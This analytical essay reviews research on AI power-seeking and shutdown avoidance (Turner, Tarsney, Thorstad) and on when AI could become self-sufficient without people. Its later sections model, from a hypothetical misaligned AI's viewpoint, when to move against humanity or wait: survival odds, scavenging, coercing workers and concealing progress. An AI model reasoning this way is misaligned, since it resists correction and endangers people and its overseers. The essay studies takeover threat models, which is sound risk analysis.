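Tarsney's agents move through decision trees in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. They maximise expected utility, though he doubts the standard argument that any well-optimised agent must do so. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules none out. In this setting, he finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, though to different degrees.

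He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose an AI could acquire either a chip factory or a fleet of cargo ships. Some goals need chips and others need ships, so nobody can say which would give the AI more power without knowing its goal. The same problem affects the choice between building factories and starting on the telescope. Factories would make many later projects possible but rule out an early telescope, so an observer who didn't know how much the AI valued an early telescope could not use power-seeking to predict its choice.

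Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to give better predictions about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, that option is at least as good as every other, whatever the agent wants. The idea is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence that could realistically take control of everything. It is much less useful for the first AI systems with long-range goals, which would choose between partial advantages. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, partly because aligning such systems may not be hard.

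### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. The weakest is that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe also requires that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad has many uses for money but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

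Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the weakest, requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Owning a factory may improve an AI's chances of achieving its goal compared with having no supplies, but not compared with buying from a reliable supplier.

Thorstad's first objection to Turner and colleagues is that their theorem concerns shutdown. It could explain why people would have trouble stopping an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to try. The conjecture about resources would have to provide that reason. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

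His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If five end states lie outside Dreamland and a hundred inside, counting them as before implies that the agent will enter Dreamland about 95 per cent of the time. If that is right, engineers could make dangerous AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong because an intelligent agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states, the number of states doesn't tell us how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown either.

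The objection defeats the counting argument as a prediction about real AI systems, but the telescope AI still has a reason to stay on. It would not value any of the hundred dream states, because none of them contains a telescope, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid shutdown. However, we can conclude this only because we know the AI's goal, and the theorem was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

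Thorstad's third objection is that reassignments of an agent's rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, no matter how many reassignments would make it do otherwise. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think only luck keeps him from having the opposite values. He expects a capable AI to learn enough about morality from its training that its good values wouldn't be just luck either.

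As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan described to it. It is much weaker evidence about how an AI would weigh people's welfare in its own plans, because a system can know what people object to without giving it any weight.

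### When other goals outweigh survival

Another paper by Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the point about multiple goals to two later theorems. In the first, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or make it less likely that someone presses it. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to keep it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its effects.

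Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. As with Russell's robot, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing might be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also see a difference between obeying and disobeying. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The reply works for an AI that cares about people, but one that didn't would have no reason to value obedience in itself, and evidence of danger would sway it only if the danger was to something it wanted.

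The second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, is about an AI in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each of these goals that favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping rewards produces others that favour carrying on, so the AI will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This is a good objection to the assumption, but experiments are needed to find out how an AI will generalise from its training when somebody wants to switch it off.

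In the survival model, securing itself first raised the AI's chance of completing a twenty-year project by 36 percentage points. An AI that also valued its makers' authority would therefore leave that authority alone if defying them would lose it more than 36 per cent of the value it placed on the finished project. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third result, the AI likewise weighs a concern for one region against a gain elsewhere. A modest concern for people could restrain an AI that had little to gain by defying them, but it might not be enough if the AI could gain nearly everything, as in Tarsney's case of absolute power.

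Engineers might also try to remove an AI's reason to survive. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, while still collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin, but an agent trained this way chooses at random whether to press it. An AI therefore need not have a reason to survive, but a company that wanted its telescope finished might not accept the loss of usefulness.

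### Would an AI trust its successors?

Peter Salib argues against self-improvement on the grounds that an AI has reason to fear more capable successors. An AI that couldn't verify a successor's goals would be in much the same position as people who can't verify the AI's goals, and the successor would be better than the AI at getting what it wants. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument about changing goals doesn't remove this fear. An agent that gives up its goal no longer counts failing at it as a loss, but an AI that builds a rival still wants its telescope.

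The fear could also affect production, because an AI that owned chip factories would need other systems to run them. Exact copies would be the safest choice, since they would be no more capable than the original and would want the same outcome. But they would want the same outcome only if the AI's goal is about the world, such as a finished telescope, and not about what happens to that particular copy. Copies could also come to differ if the AI retrained them for different jobs. Much factory work might need only narrow software with no long-range goals, which the AI would have little reason to fear.

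The difficulty comes if copies and narrow software can't do the work fast enough. Suppose capacity would double every year with more capable successors and every two years with copies alone. In the production model, the project that took 1,000 years at present capacity would then take 10.9 years with successors and 19.8 years with copies. Even with copies alone, building capacity first would save the AI about 980 years.

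Whether the AI should accept the delay depends on how safe it already is. At a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, it would do better with successors unless the chance that they ruined its project exceeded 59 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, a 9 per cent chance would be enough to make copies better. The doubling times behind these figures are invented. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has already secured itself, while one that expected to be stopped soon might take the risk of building successors. An AI afraid of successors would have one more reason to secure its survival first.

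### Which links the results support

Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the first link, that an AI would want to keep running, but only for optimal, patient agents and only if every way of reassigning rewards among outcomes counts equally. Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons not to read the theorem as the probability that the systems companies train will want to keep running. For an AI with a settled long-term goal, Russell and Clark's simpler argument is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common such goals are.

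For the second link, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when an agent would take resources, but not that it would take them first. Turner and colleagues' detour and Tarsney's unranked options both count against a general rule that an agent builds production capacity before starting the project. The order depends on the project's length, the danger and the speed of growth, as in the two simple models.

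None of the theorems supports the third link, because they all take the agent's abilities as given. Salib's argument is slightly relevant to it, since it gives a reason to think some of the fastest ways to build an industry would be risky for the AI as well.

On the fourth link, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what a powerful agent would do to a region it cared too little about, but they assume the lack of concern rather than derive it. Thorstad presses this point in his two papers, and answering him would require evidence about what AI systems learn to value.

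## What AI systems would need to maintain and reproduce themselves without people

Whether an AI could do without people depends on mines, factories and power plants, which theorems about goals don't cover. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, set a standard for self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). To meet it, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely, starting from the infrastructure they had, if every human being "suddenly dropped dead".

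The definition depends on what has been built as well as what AI systems know how to do. Cotra imagines systems that could run power plants with robots, in a world where people still do that work. If everyone died, those systems might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. She likes this feature of the definition because she expects companies to automate AI production within a couple of years of being able to.

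A self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to do three kinds of work. To keep running, it would have to repair and replace whatever wears out. It would also have to make more copies of itself, at first perhaps by compressing its software to fit more copies on the same chips, and later by building more hardware. To keep growing, it would need new sources of power and materials as the old ones ran out, and would have to cope with its own pollution and with geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. An AI with one long project needs much less. The lunar telescope system, for example, needs only repairs and replacements, and only for forty years.

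### From the quartz mine to the running chip

Making AI hardware starts with quartz. Miners drill and blast the rock, haul it away and keep the crushers running. Furnace operators heat the quartz with carbon to make raw silicon, and chemical plant workers purify it. Other workers melt the purified silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, pull it into large crystals and saw these into wafers.

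In the chip factory, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers, while other machines add, etch and clean thin layers of material. The journalist Timothy B. Lee guesses in Asterisk that these factories have already automated most routine tasks. He thinks they still need people because machines break down and because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra suggests that someone research how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is today.

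The lithography machines come from other companies, whose engineers assemble, install and adjust them. Those companies buy lenses, lasers and pumps from their own suppliers. Workers test the finished chips and mount them in servers. Builders and electricians put up the data centre, and technicians replace what fails in it. Operators run the power plants, and line crews repair the grid. Drivers and ships' crews carry goods between these places.

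Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion in Asterisk, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since thousands of components go into them. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map these dependencies properly and track how that number changes.

### How long the chips would last

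If people disappeared tomorrow, the existing chips would keep working for a while. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed their chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta still spread the cost of their AI hardware over five or six years, and that one critic thinks the hardware lasts a much shorter time.

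That critic is writing about a chip's economic life, which ends when the chip no longer earns enough to cover its costs, even if it still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply may do better to replace working chips with newer ones that do more computing per watt. An AI that couldn't get newer chips wouldn't have that option, so only the physical life of its chips would matter.

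AI chips probably last longer than the three years that some people claim is their physical limit. The software engineer Sean Goedecke traced that claim to an anonymous Google employee, quoted by an anonymous investor. He points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full use. Amazon's cloud chief also said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024.

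The best long record of GPU survival comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips (GPUs, the type of chip that also runs most AI). In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years, by Goedecke's reading of the data. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90 per cent near the cold air to just over 60 per cent further away. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that GPUs began to fail in 2016, four years after Titan started work, because silver sulfide was unexpectedly corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. It also reports three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards, so Titan lasted as long as it did partly because people repaired it.

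Newer machines may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study of its Llama model, which found a 9 per cent annual failure rate. The table compares that rate with random failures with a mean life of six years, assuming every failure is permanent and nobody replaces anything.

| Years without replacements | Chips still working, mean life of six years | Chips still working, 9% failing each year |
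|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | 19% | 39% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first column of results comes from the formula exp(−t/6), where t is in years. The formula assumes an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. But Titan's corrosion shows that chips can also age together, in which case most would work for years and then fail within a short time.

The machines around the chips might fail sooner. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that much of it needed repair by the supplier. If nobody repaired anything and each failure disabled a different machine, 22 to 46 per cent of the machines would be out of service after a year.

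Data centres already keep spare capacity to cover chip failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from one large system to project that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity to absorb GPU failures. An AI preparing to operate without people could keep far more spares. If it needed 1,000 chips running at any time, and chips lasted six years on average in use and did not deteriorate in storage, about 167 would fail each year. A stock of about 6,700 spares would then last forty years. If the AI instead ran all its chips from the start, it would need about 786,000 to have 1,000 still working after forty years.

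An AI with a modest project might do better to stockpile spare chips than to build a chip industry. It would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts for both, and robots to replace failed chips. But it would need its own chip factories only if it wanted a great deal of computing power or wanted it for a very long time.

### Closure and the last few per cent of parts

An AI that meant to grow would eventually have to make everything it used. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller, and a tape that describes all three. The constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the tape is copied directly, it doesn't have to contain a description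 of itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

One version of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine floats among ready-made parts and only has to find and join them. He had solved the logical problem of self-reproduction, but a real factory would also have to make the parts. In 1980, a NASA study group designed such a factory for the Moon. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil and build a second factory in about a year. The group expected the factory to make most of its own parts and get some, including electronics, from Earth. The share of its own parts that such a system can make is called its closure.

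A system with high closure still depends on outside supplies. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes from Earth, so growing from one factory to 128 takes 508 tonnes of shipments. If the shipments stop, so does growth. At 99 per cent closure, the same tonnage would support four times as many new factories, but only full closure would remove the need for shipments.

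Chips are the hardest parts for a self-reproducing factory to make itself because the industry behind them is so large. A chip weighs a few grams, but making it takes clean rooms, extremely pure chemicals and lithography machines, and many of the machines in a chip factory contain chips themselves. To make the last few per cent of its own mass, a factory might have to become many times bigger. The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa accepts this conclusion and suggests in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) that machine life in space might take the form of organisms the size of factories.

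A shortage of one part can limit a whole industry, even if the part is much simpler than a chip. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of robot components with the number a humanoid robot needs. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, so building a million humanoids would hardly affect supply. But it makes only about three million planetary reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else uses any. A shortage of chips would be much harder to fix, because chip factories work in nanometres, while reducers can be machined to tolerances of micrometres without a clean room.

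The world's industry as a whole already makes all its own parts, because there is nowhere else to get them. An AI that took over that industry would not have to start from a 100-tonne seed, as the lunar factory would, but it would lack the labour that people now supply.

### An estimate of more than a century

Yamakawa concluded that AI systems would probably need more than a hundred years, at the current level of technology, to become fully independent of human support. To reach this estimate, he listed, with ChatGPT's help, 21 technologies that an AI would need, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each would be to achieve.

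The models rated each technology from 1, for problems solvable within a few months to several years, to 5, for problems that may take over a century. They did this for four situations: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, on Earth without people, and in space without people. In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest items. For AI systems alone on Earth, the estimates in two of these runs were a century or more for many of the technologies. In the other two, they were several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethical capability.

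The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the order and rated space without people as the easiest case. Most technologies there got about 2.5, which would mean a few decades. Yamakawa gives reasons why this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight and no regulation. But two runs with the same family of models gave opposite answers, which suggests that the models' ratings on this question are not stable.

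The headline figure, "over a century," is also just the label at the top of the rating scale, so any technology that a model rated extremely hard would receive it. The English version of the prompt printed in the paper describes the two situations without people in identical words. The list of technologies includes judging by human ethical standards, which an AI would not need if it only had to survive. The models gave their ratings in 2023. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much and notes that they took little account of how AI could speed up its own research. The ratings are useful mainly as a checklist and for the fairly consistent finding that self-replication would be harder than the other hardware problems.

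### How quickly could factories and robots double?

The case for building capacity before starting a large project depends on how fast that capacity could grow. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that speed in two ways in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It assumes present-day machinery directed by cheap and abundant AI. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the conclusions.

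One estimate of how quickly factories could pay for their own duplication divides their physical capital by the value they add each year. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for another in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives about two years. (Forethought prints both figures in billions but must mean trillions.)

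Forethought then adjusts this figure:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the time a little.
- The calculation ignores the cost of human labour, very roughly half of the total. Forethought thinks robots would cost less, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the rest.
- Direction by very capable AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four.

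The resulting doubling time is about one year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the last adjustment, which is a guess. Without it, the doubling time stays near two years.

The data also have limits, because they include goods such as food and medicines that can't be used to build factories, and leave out the mines and power plants that would have to double as well. Mines and power plants generally need more capital for each dollar of yearly output. Machines also wear out, and if a tenth of the stock failed each year, a doubling time of two years would become 2.8. But the simple division assumes that new factories contribute nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If they started producing immediately, two years would shrink to about 1.4.

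The other estimate starts from humanoid robots. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and one that was also directed as well as the best workers would do twice as much as that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to build, its work would cover that cost in five months.

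This is too fast, as Forethought points out, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If the maker now spreads that cost over ten years, doubling the number of robots every year would require a whole new set of factories each year, and the price of each robot would have to cover ten times as much of the factory cost. Doubling in five months would also require builders to finish factories in weeks instead of one or two years. Forethought thinks these problems fade at a doubling time of about two years, so it estimates one to two years. It then lowers its estimate to about a year or less because AI could replace the human planning and engineering that make up perhaps half of a robot's price.

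Forethought writes that a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, enough to cover factory costs five times as high, but two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months. The error matters little because factory costs are only part of the price. The $240,000 figure is a bigger problem. Employers pay a worker $40,000 when manual labour is scarce enough to be worth that much, and hundreds of millions of tireless robots would lower the price of that labour. The estimate also assumes a $100,000 robot that can do any manual job, and no such robot exists. Forethought itself puts less weight on this method.

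Forethought twice argues for a doubling time of about a year, but ends by saying that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years". If capacity doubled every three years instead of every year, the 1,000-year project in the production model would take about 28 years instead of 10.9.

Growth could speed up later. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the stock of robots to double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough to double the growth rate. It suggests the stock could at most speed up to doubling in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It adds that any kind of machine that improved more slowly could hold back all the others, which is the closure problem again.

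Robots are nowhere near doing this now. Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The established robotic arm industry makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its output takes roughly eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if humanoid robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that human engineers and workers run everything and that robots don't yet help to build robots, so these figures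 are estimates of how quickly people could give an AI its first large workforce. Forethought's figures cover what that workforce might do afterwards.

### Cotra and Lee on the next decades

In an Asterisk discussion with Lee, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median forecast was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

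Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds robots back. Lee points to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the case at length in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, where he predicts that the money companies are spending on training humanoids will not make them dexterous. The Deccan Herald quotes one robotics researcher, Chris Paxton, who disagrees with Brooks. Cotra suspects that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than a lack of good bodies, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

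The evidence is mixed on how much of an obstacle robot hands would be. Denain and Rivière report that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, so better software can partly make up for poor hands. But they note that Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that such hands could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, though the world's machines might first have to be redesigned with bigger knobs.

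He is more worried about repair. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. A robot also has to last long enough to replace itself before it can add to growth. That takes five months using Forethought's figures of $100,000 per robot and $240,000 of work a year.

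Lee also expects that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots will take ten to twenty years. That estimate may be too long. If output at the end of 2030 were 10 million a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2034. But this assumes that the prototype works by 2027 and that growth continues at a rate few industries of that size have managed. Brooks warns that people wrongly expect supply chains and customer support to scale up by themselves once a machine works.

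Without people, an AI could lack know-how as much as physical labor. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on these jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that future systems may learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading and experimenting. Her reply works for the gradual automation she forecasts, but Lee's scenario is a better guide to what would happen to an AI that lost its human workers before it had learned their jobs.

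Lee doubts that automating chip factories would be very profitable, since the machines may not run much faster without people. Cotra expects the profit to come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes expansion harder.

The two come closest to agreement on a weaker milestone, in which AI systems make all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They disagree about how many people the robots would need. Cotra asks whether millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks they would need far more, because the jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the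 1 per cent of the work the robots can't. The number matters to Cotra because it might be much easier for an AI to coerce or persuade a few thousand people than tens of millions.

The remaining 1 per cent is the best reason to think that Cotra's forecast may be too early. A company that has automated 99 per cent of a job can hire someone for the rest, and Lee expects that to be cheaper than a humanoid for a long time. Companies therefore have a profit motive to use fewer people but little reason to use none, and self-sufficiency requires that no stage of the stack needs people. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over the odd jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. If robots don't become that general, somebody would have to pay for full automation for reasons other than profit. An AI that wanted to be independent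 might do so, but it would first need to control a great deal of money or industry.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligent system might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research until it had tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some such way, but thinks it could take decades. Neither offers much evidence about this route, and a forecast that relies on it depends mostly on how much the forecaster expects intelligence to achieve without long experiments.

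### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

It may be hard to tell when AI systems become self-sufficient, even in retrospect. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore divides automation into milestones by what would happen to a sector's output if people stopped working in it. If nobody could farm today, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

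A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would make it more productive, because they hinder the work more than they help. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can only make a modern chess program play worse.

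The output lost by removing people and the output lost by removing machines need not add up to 100 per cent. Harvests might fall by more than 90 per cent without modern machinery, but farming still hasn't reached adequacy, because the machines can do nothing without farmers. An AI system can therefore be extremely useful in a chip factory that still depends entirely on people.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and AI production separately. She thinks research is close to adequacy and would not be totally shocked if it had already got there, although she expects AI agents left alone today to get stuck within weeks. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She argues that the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so production would then depend mainly on installing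 AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate. Cotra treats this last step as the easier one, but Lee's objections apply to it, and he thinks it always takes longer than expected.

Production adequacy would not guarantee self-sufficiency. Suppose that, without people, the stack could make only 1 per cent of the chips it makes now, and that chips last six years on average. The number in use would fall until failures matched new production, levelling off at 6 per cent of one year's present output. The AI population would slowly die out unless that many chips could run the mines, factories and power plants that chips depend on. Production supremacy is far more than survival requires. By then, Cotra writes, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

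## Whether dependence on people would hold an AI back

An AI that couldn't yet run its own mines, factories and power plants would need the people who do, so killing them would probably kill the AI too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts uses the AI's dependence on people to reply that both sides in a conflict can lose.

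AI Impacts thinks a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but could be confident of this only after trying. Much of the knowledge behind advanced chips is unwritten, as Lee also argued, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Good robot hands would reduce the risk of failure but not remove it, since even people with good hands have to learn a trade.

The AI could practise first, but then people would be more likely to notice. It is much easier to tell whether a superintelligence is making chips or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals, which may be very hard to detect. The AI could also force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it had learned their jobs. But it would need all the relevant people, who live all over the world, and AI Impacts thinks getting them all would be much harder than winning over a small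 group the AI chose.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this for an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources. Dependence on people would therefore restrain only an AI that plans far ahead and understands what keeps it running. A weaker system could do enormous damage without considering that it needs people to keep its power on.

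Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would depend on people at first. In remarks that Johannes Mayer quotes, he says that an AI connected to the internet would probably find it quickest to get people to do the early physical work. Once it had nanofactories, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, it would no longer need people, and all this "need not be advertised to the world at large". He and AI Impacts therefore put the steps in the same order, but they disagree about how long the dependence would last and whether anybody would notice it ending.

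### Living on what people left behind

AI Impacts expects a careful AI to test every skill it needs before it acts. A commenter on its essay complains that it leaves out the AI's point of view and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulty. According to the commenter, the AI could act before it had a chip factory, as long as it was confident of building one before its chips ran out. It could also send all the remaining fuel and electricity to its data centres, since homes and offices would be empty.

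Suppose everyone died and left behind one AI, as clever as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvaged another chip and panel, they could start another copy of the AI. Each robot they built from salvaged parts would speed up the search. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and the AI could take parts from every house, warehouse and data centre. It might need a very long time to learn to make new chips, but it could keep running on salvaged parts in the meantime.

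People usually object that this equipment would fail within weeks or months without industry to support it. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and the grid might collapse within days. That is a serious problem for an AI spread across large data centres, but much less of one for an AI running on a chip with its own solar panel. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid does, but a good engineer with some batteries and wire could get round that. If the AI had its own power supply, it could probably rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

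The robots look like the weaker part of the plan. In Asterisk, Lee described prototypes that need repairs after a few days. Suppose each of the two robots works for four days on average before it breaks down, and the other takes a day to mend it. There is a 22 per cent chance that the second robot breaks down during that day, leaving neither able to mend the other. On average, the pair would last about two weeks. If each robot worked for a year between breakdowns, they would last more than 180 years, provided they could always find the parts. The robots in a large fleet wouldn't all be broken at once by chance, but they would still have to mend each other faster than they broke down.

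Chips would be a less urgent problem. Suppose the AI kept 10,000 chips running, each lasting six years on average, and had a million more in storage, with half of those left spoiling every thirty years. The stored chips would last about 117 years. The AI might also manage with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which developed to make chips cheaply. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams. This method is far too slow for today's manufacturers, but the machines are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines.

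All this assumes that one chip can run a mind like von Neumann's. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI runs its first unmonitored copy on 2,000 graphics chips, according to SuperSummary's study guide. An AI of that size would need a small power plant, cooling and a lot of maintenance, so the objection about industry would apply again.

Even if scavenging worked, it would be a poor start for an AI with large projects. The AI would give up the world's factories and the people who know how to run them, and might spend decades getting back to where it began. If it could stay safe among people for a few years, it would do better to let them build its factories.

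### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an AI that moved against people today would have a 30 per cent chance of surviving, which would require overcoming them and then keeping itself running until it could make everything it needed. If it waited five years while robots and factories multiplied, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. But it would face a hazard rate h during those years, so its overall chance would be 0.95 × exp(−5h).

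| Yearly hazard rate while waiting | Chance of getting through five years | Chance of lasting if it waits | Chance of lasting if it acts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 58% | 30% |
| 20% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| 30% | 22% | 21% | 30% |

Waiting is better at 20 per cent and worse at 30, and the two choices are equal at about 23 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The 30 per cent depends on how a conflict that has never happened would turn out, and on the unsettled question of whether an AI could survive by scavenging. The 95 per cent depends on how well robots would replace human workers, and the five years on how quickly they would multiply. The hazard rate here includes the chance that people replace the AI with a newer model or that another AI defeats it. The AI might estimate some of these chances better than people could, but it would have no past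 cases to learn from either.

Experts disagree most about the length of the wait. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, an interview summary, reports Cotra's view that AI systems better than the best people at any remote computer task could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and within one or two years could be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without people. If the wait lasted two years, the AI would do better to wait at any hazard rate below 58 per cent. Lee expected ten to twenty years to pass between a good prototype and cheap, reliable robots everywhere. The limit falls to about 12 per cent for a ten-year wait and about 6 per cent for a twenty-year wait.

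Slow progress in robotics therefore gives people longer to find and correct a misaligned AI, but it also means that an AI that expected to be replaced soon would gain less by waiting. But an AI that acted early in a world with few robots would be less likely to last, so the 30 per cent would fall as well. If it fell to 10 per cent, the AI would do better to wait five years at any hazard rate below 45 per cent.

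An AI in danger also would not wait until it was certain of success. At a hazard rate of 20 per cent a year, an AI with a 30 per cent chance of lasting should wait another year only if that would raise the chance above 37 per cent. An AI with an 85 per cent chance should stop waiting, because another year would have to raise its chance above 100 per cent to justify the delay. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, an AI could reasonably wait until it was almost sure.

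Fear of a rival superintelligence is probably the strongest reason for an AI to act early. As *But why would the AI kill us* points out, a rival might threaten it even if people could not. The AI would have to slow down other AI projects, come to terms with the rival or get ahead of it, because hiding or behaving well wouldn't remove the danger.

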